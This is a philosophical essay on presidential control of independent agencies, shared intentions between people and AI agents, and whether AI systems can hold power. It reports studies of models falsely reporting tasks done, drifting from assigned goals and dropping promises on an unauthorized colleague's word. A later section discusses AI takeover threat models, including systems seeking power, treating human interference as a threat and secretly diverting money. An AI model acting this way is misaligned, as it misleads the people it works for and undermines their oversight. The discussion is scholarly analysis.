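The FTC now has only two commissioners, both Republicans. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can probably also fire the members of dozens of similar commissions at will. Sotomayor listed agencies responsible for energy supplies, nuclear power, dangerous products and chemical accidents.

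The central bank is an exception for now. On the same day, the justices ruled five to four that Lisa Cook could remain a Federal Reserve governor while her case continues, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Congressional Research Service describes that decision more broadly, as upholding the governors' protection from removal because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history. The majority in Slaughter's case left open what happens to specialized courts such as the Tax Court, and did not address officials below the top rank. In August, CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test of presidential power* (2026) reported that in the autumn an appeals court would consider the firing of two immigration judges.

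Justice Gorsuch agreed with the majority but worried about the consequences. He wrote that the powers of the independent agencies still exist and "have just been reassigned to the President". Congress might never have granted such broad powers if it had known that presidents would control them, and to take them back it would now probably need enough votes to override a veto. He also thought that a president's authority over all the agencies could be greater than the sum of its parts. A company that could survive an investigation by one agency might not survive an investigation, a new rule and a prosecution from three agencies acting together.

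This is very close to Weber's claim about the occupying army. The statutes, staff and files are the same as before, and whoever controls the top positions can use them for new purposes. It also illustrates the passive kind of power that Abizadeh calls elicitory. In 1935, the justices reasoned that someone who holds an office only at another's pleasure cannot be relied on to resist that person's will. A president may never need to fire another commissioner if those who remain take care to do what he would like.

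Congress could still make the agencies harder for a president to use, though for the FTC this would largely mean limiting what the agency itself can do. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a simple majority to act. Coleman measures a body's power to act by the share of possible vote combinations that pass a proposal. When five commissioners decide by majority, 16 of the 32 combinations pass it, so the commission's power to act is 1/2. If four votes were required, only 6 combinations would pass it, and the figure would fall to 3/16. Since no more than three commissioners may belong to one party, the president's party would then need at least one vote from outside it. The rule would have to require four votes rather than a fraction such as four fifths of those present, because a president could reach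 that fraction by firing everyone who disagreed with him. Even with a four-vote rule, he could stop the commission from acting by leaving seats empty.

### Lasting power without an organization

Power that belongs to an office can outlast everyone who uses it. The FTC has had authority over unfair competition for more than a century, and all of the agency's original commissioners are dead. An account of power based only on particular people and their personal qualities would miss this, though few individualists have held that view.

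The permanence of an office does not show that an organization wields its power as a group agent. English lawyers called the king a "corporation sole", a corporation with only one member at a time, and they applied the same term to a parish parson, whose rights over church land passed to the next parson when he died. The parson's office was permanent, but it involved no group whose votes had to be combined and no judgement that differed from the parson's own.

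The FTC could fall on either side of this line without any change in its formal powers. Suppose five commissioners vote independently on whether a merger would raise prices and whether it would bring any offsetting benefit. Like the board with the dangerous plant, they could block a merger that most of them would have allowed. On List and Pettit's theory, it would then be reasonable to say that the commission had blocked it. If each commissioner instead votes as she thinks the president would wish, knowing his views will be enough to predict the commission's decisions. Which case describes the FTC depends on how its commissioners vote when the president's wishes conflict with their own judgement.

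## Whether AI systems can share intentions with people

Organizations act mostly through people doing things together, such as voting on a merger or preparing a bid. Many philosophers think this requires collective intentionality, the capacity of several agents to intend, believe or accept something together. If an organization's power rests on its members' shared intentions, an AI system can add to that power as a member only if it can share those intentions. Otherwise it adds to that power as a tool, like a delivery van, by increasing what the members can do.

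On Pettit's theory, organizations don't depend on shared intentions. Members need only go along knowingly with their parts, as the reluctant bank officer does. Reductionists have more reason to care about shared intentions, because these might explain how people can act as a group without any mind besides their own.

Suppose a roofing firm wants the contract to replace a school's roof. Its bid manager, Helen, has until noon on Friday to submit a tender, a formal offer to do the work at a stated price. She prepares it with an AI agent, a language model that can use software and carry out a task over many steps. The agent collects suppliers' quotes and drafts the cost schedule in a shared file, where Helen sets the profit margin and the dates.

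### Plans that fit together

Michael Bratman builds shared intentions out of individual ones. On the account he developed from 1992 onwards, two people share an intention to prepare a tender, roughly, if:

- each intends that they prepare it together;
- each intends that this happen partly through the other's intention, so that their intentions interlock;
- each intends that their detailed plans mesh, meaning that they can carry out all of them;
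- each responds to what the other intends and does as the work goes on;
- all of this is common knowledge, so that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

To show why shared intentions must interlock, Bratman describes a gangster who intends that he and another man go to New York together, and plans to do so by locking the man in the boot of his car. They might both arrive, but they would not have shared an intention to go. Likewise, an AI agent that got the tender in on time by forging Helen's approval would not have shared an intention with her to submit it.

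Plans can mesh without being identical. If one of two house painters wants cheap paint and the other wants to buy it from a particular shop, they can buy cheap paint there. If one wants the house red all over and the other wants it blue, one of them has to change plans. Similarly, if Helen plans to promise that the roof will be finished by the end of August, and the agent has priced the job using slate that arrives in October, at least one of them must be ready to change plans.

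Bratman's theory is the easiest of the main theories for an AI system to satisfy, because he defines an intention by what it does. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) lists the functions that he and others identified. An intention leads an agent to work out how to achieve it, reject conflicting intentions, and track whether its attempts succeed, none of which requires consciousness. An AI agent has a state with these functions if its goal of finishing the tender leads it to follow up on a missing quotation, reject slate that would arrive late, and check that the upload worked.

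*Acting with AI* (2026) applies Bratman's conditions to legal liability but denies that current AI systems form we-intentions or take part in genuine common knowledge. It concludes that they create only a "functional illusion" of shared activity. Denying that they form we-intentions is hard to reconcile with a theory that defines intentions by their function, because a system that performed the whole function would have the intention. The denial is more plausible for common knowledge. A note that Helen and the agent have both read, and that each can see the other has read, might be enough for common knowledge if knowing something only requires having and using the information. It would not be enough if the agent also had to understand what Helen has in mind.

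### Thinking as "we"

John Searle thought that no combination of individual intentions was enough for a shared intention. In 1990 he imagined business school graduates who each intend to pursue their own profit, believing that this will help humanity and that their classmates will do the same. They are not cooperating unless they have made a pact to help humanity this way. Searle concluded that "we intend" is a basic kind of mental state. In his example of two cooks making a hollandaise sauce, one cook's intention to stir derives from the shared intention to make the sauce.

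Searle still located we-intentions in individual minds, because he held that society consists only of individuals. He also held that someone can have such an intention while being wrong about everybody else. Helen could therefore we-intend to prepare the tender even if the AI system had no mind, though nobody would then share her intention.

To share the intention, the AI agent would need a we-intention of its own. Searle thought that a machine could have intentions only if it had the same causal powers as a brain, however well it handled language. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) reports that Manuel Velasquez used a similar idea to argue against corporate intentions. Velasquez held that persons have intrinsic intentionality because their beliefs and purposes exist in conscious minds, while a group has only "as-if" intentionality. Anyone who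 excludes the AI agent on this ground should therefore also deny that the roofing firm has intentions, which a reductionist can accept but List and Pettit cannot.

There is little evidence that language models have such inner understanding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers the argument that a model's words refer to things because the model produces them using a mapping between its internal states and the world. Even if this is right, it doesn't show that the model uses the mapping intentionally. The word "slate" in the cost schedule could refer to slate even if the agent meant nothing by it.

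Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller had proposed the kind of account that Searle was attacking. On their account, each member must intend to do her part, believe that the joint action is possible and that the others intend to do their parts, and believe that the others also think it possible. Tuomela later emphasized the difference between acting as a private person and acting as a group member. Someone acting as a group member acts for the group's reason, is committed together with the others to the group's goal, and counts the goal as achieved for herself only if it is achieved for all of them.

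Helen acts as a private person if she is preparing the tender for a bonus and would stop if the firm cancelled the bonus. The agent has no bonus to lose, and it collects quotations because the firm wants a tender. In this respect it may behave more like a group member than many employees do. At a symposium that Facal (2026) describes in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre raised the general objection that AI agents are given their goals. This doesn't distinguish the agent from Helen, whose manager assigned her the tender. A better reason to doubt that the agent shares the firm's intention is that people who are committed together can normally hold each other to the commitment.

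### What partners owe each other

Margaret Gilbert's theory centres on the obligations people have to each other when they act together. Her best-known example, from 1990, is two people out for a walk together. If one strides ahead without a word, the other is entitled to call him back, but she would not be entitled to call back a stranger who happened to be walking beside her. Gilbert explains the difference by a joint commitment, which people create by openly expressing their readiness to do something as a body. Each person then owes it to the others to do their part, may rebuke anyone who doesn't, and cannot end the commitment alone. This holds even if someone agreed under pressure.

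Gilbert's theory of joint commitment is less clearly individualist than the theories of Bratman, Searle and Tuomela. A joint commitment comes from what individuals express to each other, but it is not a sum of personal commitments, because anyone can drop a personal commitment by changing her mind. She calls the people it binds a plural subject. Her critics mostly agree that people behave as she describes but explain the behaviour differently. Facundo Alonso, for instance, traces partners' obligations to their reliance on each other.

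Suppose that on Wednesday the agent tells Helen it will finish the cost schedule by Thursday evening, and it doesn't. Helen sends an angry message, and the agent returns an apology and a finished schedule. It is doubtful that she has rebuked anyone, because a rebuke calls on somebody to answer for a failure, and it is unclear what it would mean for the agent to do so. It is harder still to see Helen as having obligations to the agent. If she leaves the profit margin blank until Friday morning, the agent can remind her, but few people would say that she owes it an apology. The obligations Gilbert describes are mutual, so an agent to whom nothing is owed does not qualify as a partner.

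| Condition | What it would mean for the agent | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Intending that "we" do it, with interlocking and meshing plans (Bratman) | It works towards a tender that Helen has approved, and changes the slate when she fixes the date | Functional states |
| Common knowledge (Bratman) | It and Helen can each see what the other has read and accepted | Functional states, or understanding on a stricter reading |
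| A we-intention (Searle) | It thinks of pricing the slate as part of what "we" are doing | Understanding, and on Searle's view the causal powers of a brain |
| Acting as a group member (Tuomela) | It works for the firm's reason and is committed together with its colleagues | Functional states for the reason, accountability for the commitment |
| Joint commitment (Gilbert) | It owes Helen the schedule, and she owes it the margin | Accountability in both directions |

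### Keeping to a goal

Experiments can test the functional conditions, but most pair AI agents with other AI agents or with scripted people, so they are only indirect evidence about Helen's case.

An agent that gradually stops pursuing a goal can hardly intend that "we" reach it. In a *Technical Report* (2025), Arike and colleagues call this problem goal drift and found that every agent they tested drifted under pressure. Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the test with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026). Each model was told to maximize profit at a fictional hedge fund, while stakeholders sent messages urging it to cut emissions instead. All the models except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to their goal almost perfectly for 30 steps.

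The researchers then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already steered away from its goal. Several that had resisted direct pressure followed its example. Some seemed to recognize the right goal but failed to sell the wrong shares. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the tests. These models are about a year old, but the finding matters for firms because employees often inherit half-finished work. If an earlier agent had left safety costs out of the roof estimate, its replacement might do the same.

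### Keeping track of a partner

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of AI agents on 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to its own copy of the same software while exchanging messages with its partner. A pair succeeded if the combined code passed the tests for both features. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25 percent of the time, about half as often as one agent adding both features.

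Messages helped the agents avoid editing the same lines but did not significantly raise their success rate. In one case, two agents agreed exactly where each would write but never discussed the values their code should use. Helen and her agent could make the same mistake if each kept to their own pages and they submitted an August deadline with an October slate. The researchers read 50 failures and attributed 42 percent to agents that acted as if a partner's announced work did not exist, 32 percent to commitments that were broken or could not be checked, and 26 percent to poor communication.

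Later results are better, though uneven. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 of the CooperBench tasks as faulty and reported success on 371 of the other 469. On 47 tasks that allowed a direct comparison using the same model, pairs of agents succeeded on 28 and a single agent on 26. That difference is too small to show an advantage for pairs, but it does show that the earlier deficit is avoidable. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning for teams of embodied agents such as robots, found that average success fell from 48.8 percent with two agents to 43.1 percent with four, though strong models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were comparatively stable.

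Some agents coordinate without being instructed to. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents could leave information for each other in a shared store. GPT-6 Astra agents coordinated in all 50 simulated worlds, while agents using one of Google's Pro models coordinated in none. The difference was mainly whether agents wrote anything in the store. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), by contrast, agents that had to cross a fragile bridge without making it collapse got stuck because each was waiting for the other to step on.

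So in some settings, the best models adjust to their partners well enough to meet Bratman's condition of responsiveness. These results don't show whether an agent understands its partner's intentions or only uses information about them, but the difference may not matter for Bratman's purposes.

### Keeping a promise

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mainly shows that a model does not treat an announcement as binding merely because it carries the model's name. The study tested nine models in six games, such as deciding how much to pay into a common fund. Each player had a publicly announced move and then chose its real move in private. On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6 percent of scenarios. Although this is the most alarming figure about commitments, it does not show models breaking promises they had made, because the researchers had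 assigned the announcements. The players also knew that announcements were not binding, so on Gilbert's theory nobody had entered a joint commitment.

An agent can also promise something it has no means of doing. If Helen's agent says it will check the slate price again on Thursday morning, but nothing will start it running then, the promise is empty. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, sent models 293 requests for later action, such as a reminder to pay the rent. Given no tools and no information about when they would run, four small open models made an empty promise or falsely reported the job done in 45.9 percent of replies. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4 percent, and usually said it could not help or explained how the user could do the task. The researchers also used GPT-6.1 Sol to judge the replies, including its own, but that probably doesn't explain so large a gap.

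*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Gilbert's concerns. In 1,440 scripted conversations, an assistant serving a whole team promises one member to do something later, such as book a room once the agenda is final, and then someone cancels. Under the rule the researchers adopt, only the person who received the promise, someone she names, or someone authorized by company policy can release the assistant.

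Small models often forgot that they had been released from a promise. One acknowledged the cancellation and then carried out the cancelled task in 69 percent of runs. Larger models remembered cancellations but accepted them from people who weren't entitled to make them. Without a stated policy, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83 percent of runs when an ordinary colleague directly told it to. With one paragraph explaining who may cancel, it almost always checked with the person it had promised. GPT-6 Luna handled 49 percent of cases correctly with the paragraph alone and 83 percent when it also kept a written ledger of its promises.

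These results suggest that an agent can keep commitments reliably if someone gives it the rule and a record. Du and colleagues found something similar when they replaced every member of a team of agents. The new agents' work passed 25.4 percent of tests when they inherited no rules, 34.6 percent when they could read their predecessors' rules, and 41.2 percent when software also enforced those rules. In such a team, much of the commitment belongs to the role, as in Weber's offices, and passes to whichever agent fills it.

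However, Wei and colleagues test the rule for promises, which lets the person owed give up her claim alone. Under a joint commitment, Helen could not drop the tender without the agent's agreement. To meet Gilbert's standard, the agent would have to object that she had no right to drop it, and most firms would treat that objection as a fault and have it fixed.

### Partners of a lesser kind

Bratman's conditions also seem to exclude some humans. Stephen Butterfill points out that very young children do things with others before they understand other minds, so they cannot have the nested knowledge that Bratman requires. If a toddler and her father can put away toys together, there must be simpler forms of joint action.

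In *Artificial agents in the realm of social cognition*, Anna Strasser extends to artificial agents the simpler notions that researchers use for infants and animals, such as minimal mindreading and a minimal sense of commitment. *From tools to social agents* adds that partners may realize social abilities in different ways, so a joint action can be asymmetric, with one partner meeting fuller conditions than the other. In *Quasi-Sociality*, Strasser and Schwitzgebel look for a category between using a tool and interacting with a full social partner.

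This describes the tender fairly well. Helen knows why the firm wants the job, notices misunderstandings and answers to the school for mistakes. The agent pursues the goal and revises its work when she revises hers, which a spreadsheet does not do in the same open-ended way. In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby (2025) accept that even very advanced systems fail the usual conditions for social interaction. But they argue that those conditions are too demanding and that some dealings with machines are more than tool use.

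The comparison with children is weaker on accountability. Parents scold a toddler who throws the toys back out partly because she is learning to answer for what she does. Correcting Helen's agent may improve its next schedule but does not obviously prepare it to take responsibility. Under minimal accounts, AI can therefore meet conditions like Bratman's more easily than Gilbert's.

### Agency as something people grant

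All these tests assume that examining an AI system can show whether it has what sharing an intention requires. Timaite and Castelle reject this assumption in *Agents without Agency*. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another in particular situations, often to settle who is responsible for what, rather than a property an individual has more or less of. They also warn that AI companies gain from talk of increasingly "agentic" models, because it can shift blame from the company to the software. If the tender contains a ruinous pricing error, both Helen and the software's supplier may find it convenient to blame the agent.

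The warning about blame is well founded but hard to reconcile with the theory. Saying that a company has wrongly shifted blame to its software requires a standard for who ought to bear it other than what people come to believe. Some of what the experiments measure also does not depend on attribution. For example, whether the team calls GPT-6.1 Sol an agent or a tool does not change whether it drops a promise on a colleague's word.

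Timaite and Castelle are more convincing about accountability. Examining Helen's agent could not reveal whether it can owe her anything, because owing depends partly on what others are prepared to demand and accept. The law already lets firms owe money and answer for breaches of contract, and it could in principle give AI systems a similar status. An AI system would then be answerable in law, although Gilbert's theory might still require it to be able to express its own readiness.

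### If the agent does not qualify

If the agent is not a full participant, its role depends on the theory. On Bratman's, a system without intentions is an instrument, so Helen prepares the tender alone with a very good tool. On Searle's, she may sincerely think "we", but she is mistaken about having a partner. The agent is an instrument while she directs it, and part of her environment when she has to work around what it does, as she would work around rain on the day of the roof survey. On Tuomela's, it resembles an outside surveyor whose figures the team uses. Only the minimal accounts make it a participant, though a lesser one.

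On Gilbert's theory, Helen's joint commitments are with her colleagues, and perhaps with the people who supply the agent, so they are the ones she can rebuke when the schedule is late.

Stoutland (2008), in *The Ontology of Social Agency*, would attribute the intention to bid for the roof to the firm rather than to individuals, so the firm could have it whether or not the agent shares anything with Helen. He accuses most theorists of shared intention of an individualist bias, because they let intentions have social content but attribute them only to individuals. Only an orchestra can play a symphony, and only a corporation can declare a dividend on its shares. Like List and Pettit, he holds that a company can have attitudes that none of its members shares. But he also thinks that a group would have no attitudes if its members had none, so he could not attribute an intention to a firm that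 consisted only of instruments.

The agent could fail the test and still matter to the firm's power. If Helen can submit forty tenders a month with the agent and only ten without it, the agent enables the firm to win far more work. On the reductive account, this extra power belongs to Helen and her colleagues, and the agent is one of their resources.

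## Whether an AI system can hold power

Helen directed her agent and checked its work, so it made sense to count it among her resources. Other AI systems work with much less supervision. Suppose a lender lets one run its small-business lending. The system reads applications, asks for missing documents, sets interest rates and decides who gets a loan. Its instructions are to earn as much as possible while keeping losses on unpaid loans below 3 percent. Omar, a baker, applies for money to replace his oven, and the system refuses him without any employee reading his application. The power to refuse him might belong to the system, to the lender, or to the people who run the lender or built the system.

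### From companies to machines

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that anyone who accepts companies as agents should be prepared to accept some AI systems too. Companies and AI systems are not human, but both can pursue goals and affect the social world. He keeps the definition of an intentional agent that he and Pettit had used for groups, which requires beliefs, goals and the ability to act on them, whatever the agent is made of. He distinguishes biological, electronic and social "hardware", and suggests that a company is a kind of AI system that runs on people.

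The lending system seems to fit the definition. It has internal states that represent Omar's income and debts, has targets for profit and losses, and can refuse him a loan.

List thinks we have reason to believe that something is real if our best explanations require it. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields for this reason, and economists cannot easily explain what firms do without attributing goals to them. Moen would reply that the goals of a firm's members explain its behaviour well enough. That reply does not work for the lending system, which has no members. To explain its refusals without mentioning its goals, we would have to cite its code or its designers' wishes, and both may fail to explain why it turned down a particular baker.

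In *The Handover*, Runciman (2023) compares AI to modern states and corporations, which he describes as artificial agents that people built for their own convenience and then could not be sure of controlling. In his account, they were the forerunners of AI, and their wealth and power later made it possible. They also spread somewhat as machines do, since the same blueprint works in places as different as Denmark and South Korea. Runciman considers the objection that states and corporations are "just an extension of us" because they consist of people, and he grants that they have never entirely escaped their human make-up. Machines do not consist of people, so companies are an imperfect precedent for them. But this difference also makes it harder to describe a machine as an extension of the people around it.

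### Whether the system could have done otherwise

Lukes holds that an agent has power only if she could act otherwise, and a computer following an algorithm seems unable to. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) tries to resolve this difficulty. He counts a system as having free will if it is an intentional agent, has alternatives to choose from, and has causal control over what it does. On his account, free will does not require consciousness or exemption from the laws of nature.

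List argues that whether a system has alternatives depends on the level at which we describe it. Given the exact state of every circuit, the lending system could only have refused Omar. A description of its goals and information leaves out most of that detail, and might have been compatible with asking him for another bank statement. List thinks people also have choices at this coarser level, though their neurons may be just as deterministic. To test for causal control, he uses the difference-making test he developed with Menzies. The system controls the refusal if it would not have refused Omar without its goal of limiting losses, and would still have refused him if its circuits had realized that goal slightly differently.

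Another objection is that most AI systems do nothing until someone prompts them, so a person is in charge. List compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for a long time and responds to threats nobody had defined in advance. The lending system is more like the drone, since someone instructed it once and it has handled every application since.

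List requires that explaining a system as a chooser be clearly better than explaining it any other way, so that a thermostat does not count as having free will. He thinks this also excludes a chess computer, because a fixed rule that assigns a move to every position explains its play equally well. But List is adapting Dennett's approach, and a chess computer was one of Dennett's examples of an agent. List also admits in a footnote that stating the rule may require mentioning the computer's objective. He says that a system qualifies if it is too complex for other explanations to be practical, which makes free will depend partly on how much an observer can calculate. The test is still useful for clear cases. It would exclude a short credit-scoring formula used by the lender, but a system that questions applicants and revises its view of them has a much better claim to free will.

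### What each theory implies for the lending system

The reductive account gives two answers, because "individual" can mean a human being or any single agent. If it means a human being, the lending system holds no power, whatever it can do, and the refusal Omar received must reflect some person's power. If it means any single agent, the system can hold power provided it is an agent, and this requires no claim about groups. Someone could consistently believe that the lender is only a set of people and contracts and that its software has power of its own.

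Individualists who prefer the first meaning need a reason for it. Weber's reason was that we can understand people from the inside, but can understand machines only through the purposes of their makers and users. This is plausible for a loom but less so for the lending system, because its makers may not know why it refused Omar, and the best explanation may be that it had concluded his bakery would fail.

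The non-reductive view is more welcoming, since it already accepts agents without brains. However, its main argument for companies does not carry over. List and Pettit relied on boards whose majorities contradict one another, and the lending system has no members whose votes could conflict. (If its builders made it out of several models that vote, the argument might apply, but then the system would itself be a small organization.)

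List concedes that he has no comparable proof for AI but denies that he needs one. The proof is needed for companies because a company's attitudes supervene on its members' attitudes, so one might suspect that they are nothing more than those attitudes. People cause an AI system to be as it is, but the system does not consist of them, and its attitudes do not supervene on anybody's. Suppose new repayment data make the lending system warier of bakeries. Its attitudes have changed, although nobody at the lender or the developer has changed their mind about anything.

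List is right about this, but the point only removes an objection and does not establish that the system is an agent.

| View | Can the lending system hold power? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Only human beings hold power | No | The meaning of "individual" |
| Any single agent can hold power, but groups cannot | Yes, if it is an agent | Its goals and what it can do about them |
| Some organizations hold power of their own | Yes, if it is an agent | The same facts, with no help from the argument about votes |
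| Some power has no holder | Perhaps, but it may only pass on what the market requires | Whether other lenders would also refuse Omar |

Someone can therefore change sides in the dispute about companies without changing her mind about the lending system.

### Being treated as powerful

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of societal actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They try to avoid questions about minds by counting an entity as an actor when others have to organize their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions that call for a response, and cannot easily bypass it. They argue that lawyers and officials came to treat companies as actors for similar practical reasons, without settling whether a company has a soul. A market does not meet their criterion because it has no clear boundaries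 and makes no identifiable decisions.

The lending system meets this criterion. Omar has to send it whatever documents it requires, the branch manager treats its refusal as final, and the lender no longer employs anyone who could assess the bakery instead.

But being treated as powerful is neither sufficient nor necessary for holding power. A traffic light meets the criterion, since drivers plan around it, treat a red signal as an instruction and cannot easily ignore it. It also has clear boundaries and distinct outputs, unlike a market. Yet it has no power over drivers, although the officials who set its timing have some. And an AI system that secretly diverted money from a bank for years could ruin the bank without anyone treating the system as an actor.

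Being treated as powerful can still be a source of power. The lending system's refusals take effect because other people accept them, as a president's veto does on Searle's account. A system with goals could use that acceptance to pursue them, but a traffic light could not, because it has no goals. Acceptance can therefore create a power only if there is an agent to hold it.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also argue that an entity that wields independent power over society is by definition an actor. This assumes that the system, rather than the people behind it, wields the power, which a sceptic would deny. Their proposal works better as advice to regulators, who can demand that someone explain and correct the lending system's decisions without knowing whether it has beliefs. For that purpose, they rightly emphasize that a system can be hard to remove once an organization has rebuilt its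 procedures around it.

### What kind of power an AI system might have

Even if AI systems can hold power, people need not lose any. Bales shows in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that inferring such a loss confuses power-to with power-over. People who warn about AI seizing power usually have in mind things like money and technology, which help an agent achieve almost any goal. These give an agent power-to, which it can gain without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who finds a cure for cancer grows richer, and her patients can also do more than before.

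Power-over is different because it requires someone for the agent to have power over. Bales says that it has a "dual nature", meaning that whenever one party gains it, another is disempowered. But his example of an honourable basketball coach, taken from the philosopher Amy Allen, suggests that only illegitimate power-over, which Bales calls domination, always disempowers someone. The coach decides how the players train and who plays where, but the players agreed to this and benefit from it, so it would be odd to call them disempowered.

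If the lending system is an agent, it has power-over in Dahl's sense, since it can get Omar to send his tax returns and accept a higher interest rate. It also has a little power-to, because it can use the lender's money, but only to make loans. It is less clear whether the system dominates Omar. Bales mentions one view on which power over someone is domination unless the agent exercises it for that person's benefit, and another on which it is not domination if the person does in fact benefit. If the system offered Omar a loan only for profit, but the loan suited him, the system would dominate him on the first view but not on the second.

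Bales distinguishes two further ways people could lose power. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a good life, for instance to get food and shelter or form friendships. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over where civilization is going. AI systems gaining power-to would not automatically cause either loss, but it could. Because some resources are scarce, a system that acquires land or factories may leave less for everyone else. A system that reshapes the world for its own purposes may also make it a worse place for people to live.

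Whether an AI system has a reason to seek power depends largely on the scope of its goals. Bales contrasts a system that has to advise on one share trade within a minute with a system that wants as much money as possible, for ever and by any means. The first has no use for control over civilization, while the second might see even slight human interference as a threat. The lending system falls in between. Its goal includes the phrase "as much as possible" but covers only one lender's loans, and nothing in its instructions gives it a reason to care who governs the country.

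Even an ambitious AI system would not necessarily use force on people. Bales points out that trade often takes fewer resources and is safer than conquest, and that people who came under attack could try to shut the system down, perhaps with help from other AI systems. He also argues that a system would want power over people mainly in an intermediate range of ability. A weak system couldn't get that power, and a very strong one might gain little from human labour and face little threat from human opposition. Bales mostly assumes that AI systems will seek and get power and will not care about human flourishing, so these arguments concern what the systems would do with power. He guesses, however, that they will not seek it insatiably.

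### The case that the power stays with people

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has argued for decades that AI systems are artefacts and that people should answer for them. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, Bryson (2026) writes that nobody can build an artefact that is a human's peer. She argues that if people gave responsibility to something a factory can quickly copy, it would become "just a vector of power for capital". She regards the largest AI models, which are harder to copy, as corporate infrastructure, and adds that corporations are not people either. She would therefore reject both List's conclusion and the precedent he bases it on.

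Her terms easily describe Omar's case. The lender's executives chose the 3 percent limit and can change it tomorrow. By Abizadeh's test, they have power over lending to bakeries if bakeries would get loans once the executives came to favour it. On this description, the system merely assists them, as a payroll clerk assists in closing a plant. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that AI can alter relations of power without acting independently, because surveillance, prediction and automated decisions may increase the influence of whoever controls them. This can happen even when the technology does exactly what its operators intend.

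Bryson allows that AI systems can be called agents. In the talk abstract *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, Bryson (2026) recalls an older use of "agent" that covers both animals and artificial creatures, and she treats legal and moral agency as further questions. She is also horrified that people hand over their passwords and credit cards to systems that no one has validated. Her horror makes most sense if such a system can do things its user did not want. A guard dog is nobody's peer and owes nobody an explanation, but it can keep people out of a yard, even people its owner has invited. Bryson's arguments about justice and responsibility therefore leave room for an artefact to have some power.

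*Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* (Courtenage, 2023) raises another objection by comparing an intelligent machine to a victim of covert manipulation. The machine may choose its actions, but it is not responsible for them because its designers fixed the beliefs and desires behind the choice. People design companies too, but Courtenage thinks companies escape this problem because they act through human members who can choose freely. An engineer or director who goes along with a company's harmful plan might have refused. On this view, List cannot simply extend his conclusions about companies to machines.

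Courtenage is discussing responsibility, however, and an agent can have power without having created its own goals. A brainwashed soldier may deserve no blame for firing his gun, but he is able to fire it. His handlers have power over whether he fires if they can call him off, but they lose that power if they lose contact with him. Courtenage allows that a machine might be responsible if its design were abstract enough to leave it real freedom. An instruction to earn as much as possible leaves many choices open, although the 3 percent limit reduces them.

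List answers objections of this kind by comparing designers to parents. Parents shape their child, but she is a separate agent, and people don't normally hold them responsible for what she does as an adult. The comparison counts against the claim that whoever made something must hold all its power. But parents cannot rewrite an adult daughter's ambitions overnight, copy her or switch her off, whereas the lender can do all of these to its system. List accepts that people can be responsible for what a system does if they knowingly operate it, authorize its use or design it. The comparison with parents becomes weaker the more control these people keep over the system.

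The power may also be divided between the executives and the system. The executives can decide how much risk the lender takes, while the system decides whether to refuse Omar or the florist next door to stay within that limit. The procurement officers in Best and colleagues' Russian study were in a similar position, since they affected what an orphanage paid for boots but didn't set its budget. If the executives read every refusal and reversed those they disliked, they would hold both powers.

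### Evidence about goals, independence and resistance

An AI system can be an agent in some respects and not in others. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* describes a system's agency by how goal-directed and autonomous it is, and by how well it can affect its surroundings directly, plan far ahead and act for reasons. The lending system affects its surroundings directly but may not plan beyond the end of a loan. Describing a system this way lets us ask which powers it holds without first deciding whether it is really an agent.

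Evidence of a goal is strongest when a system reaches the same result by new means after someone blocks the old ones. If the lender stopped the system from seeing bank statements and it began asking applicants for supplier invoices, the goal of limiting losses would explain the change better than fixed rules would. Most models in the hedge fund tests by Menon and colleagues kept to their goal under direct pressure, which is some evidence of stable goals, though the researchers had assigned those goals. Evidence about internal states also matters. List cites a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found that language models' representations of places and dates stay the same when a prompt is reworded. A system that merely matched words to words would have less need for such representations.

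One could test for independence by varying what people want and what the system aims at separately. Suppose the executives came to favour lending to bakeries but gave no new instructions. If the system then approved bakeries because it had picked up the executives' wishes from their emails, its decisions would still depend on what they wanted, much as the godfather's henchmen act on his aims without orders. If nothing changed until someone rewrote the instructions, the executives would have less power over each case than they may think, but they would still have power over the policy. If the system kept refusing bakeries under the new instructions because its own estimate of the risk outweighed them, that would be much better evidence that the power was the system's.

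What counts as one system also matters. The lender may run thousands of copies of a model that its competitors use too. List attributes free will to the whole system a computer runs, not to the computer itself. Bales leaves open whether many copies are many systems or one. The lender's copies could reasonably count as a single holder of power if they share records and work towards the same loss limit. A competitor's copies have different records and instructions, so they could not reasonably count as part of that holder.

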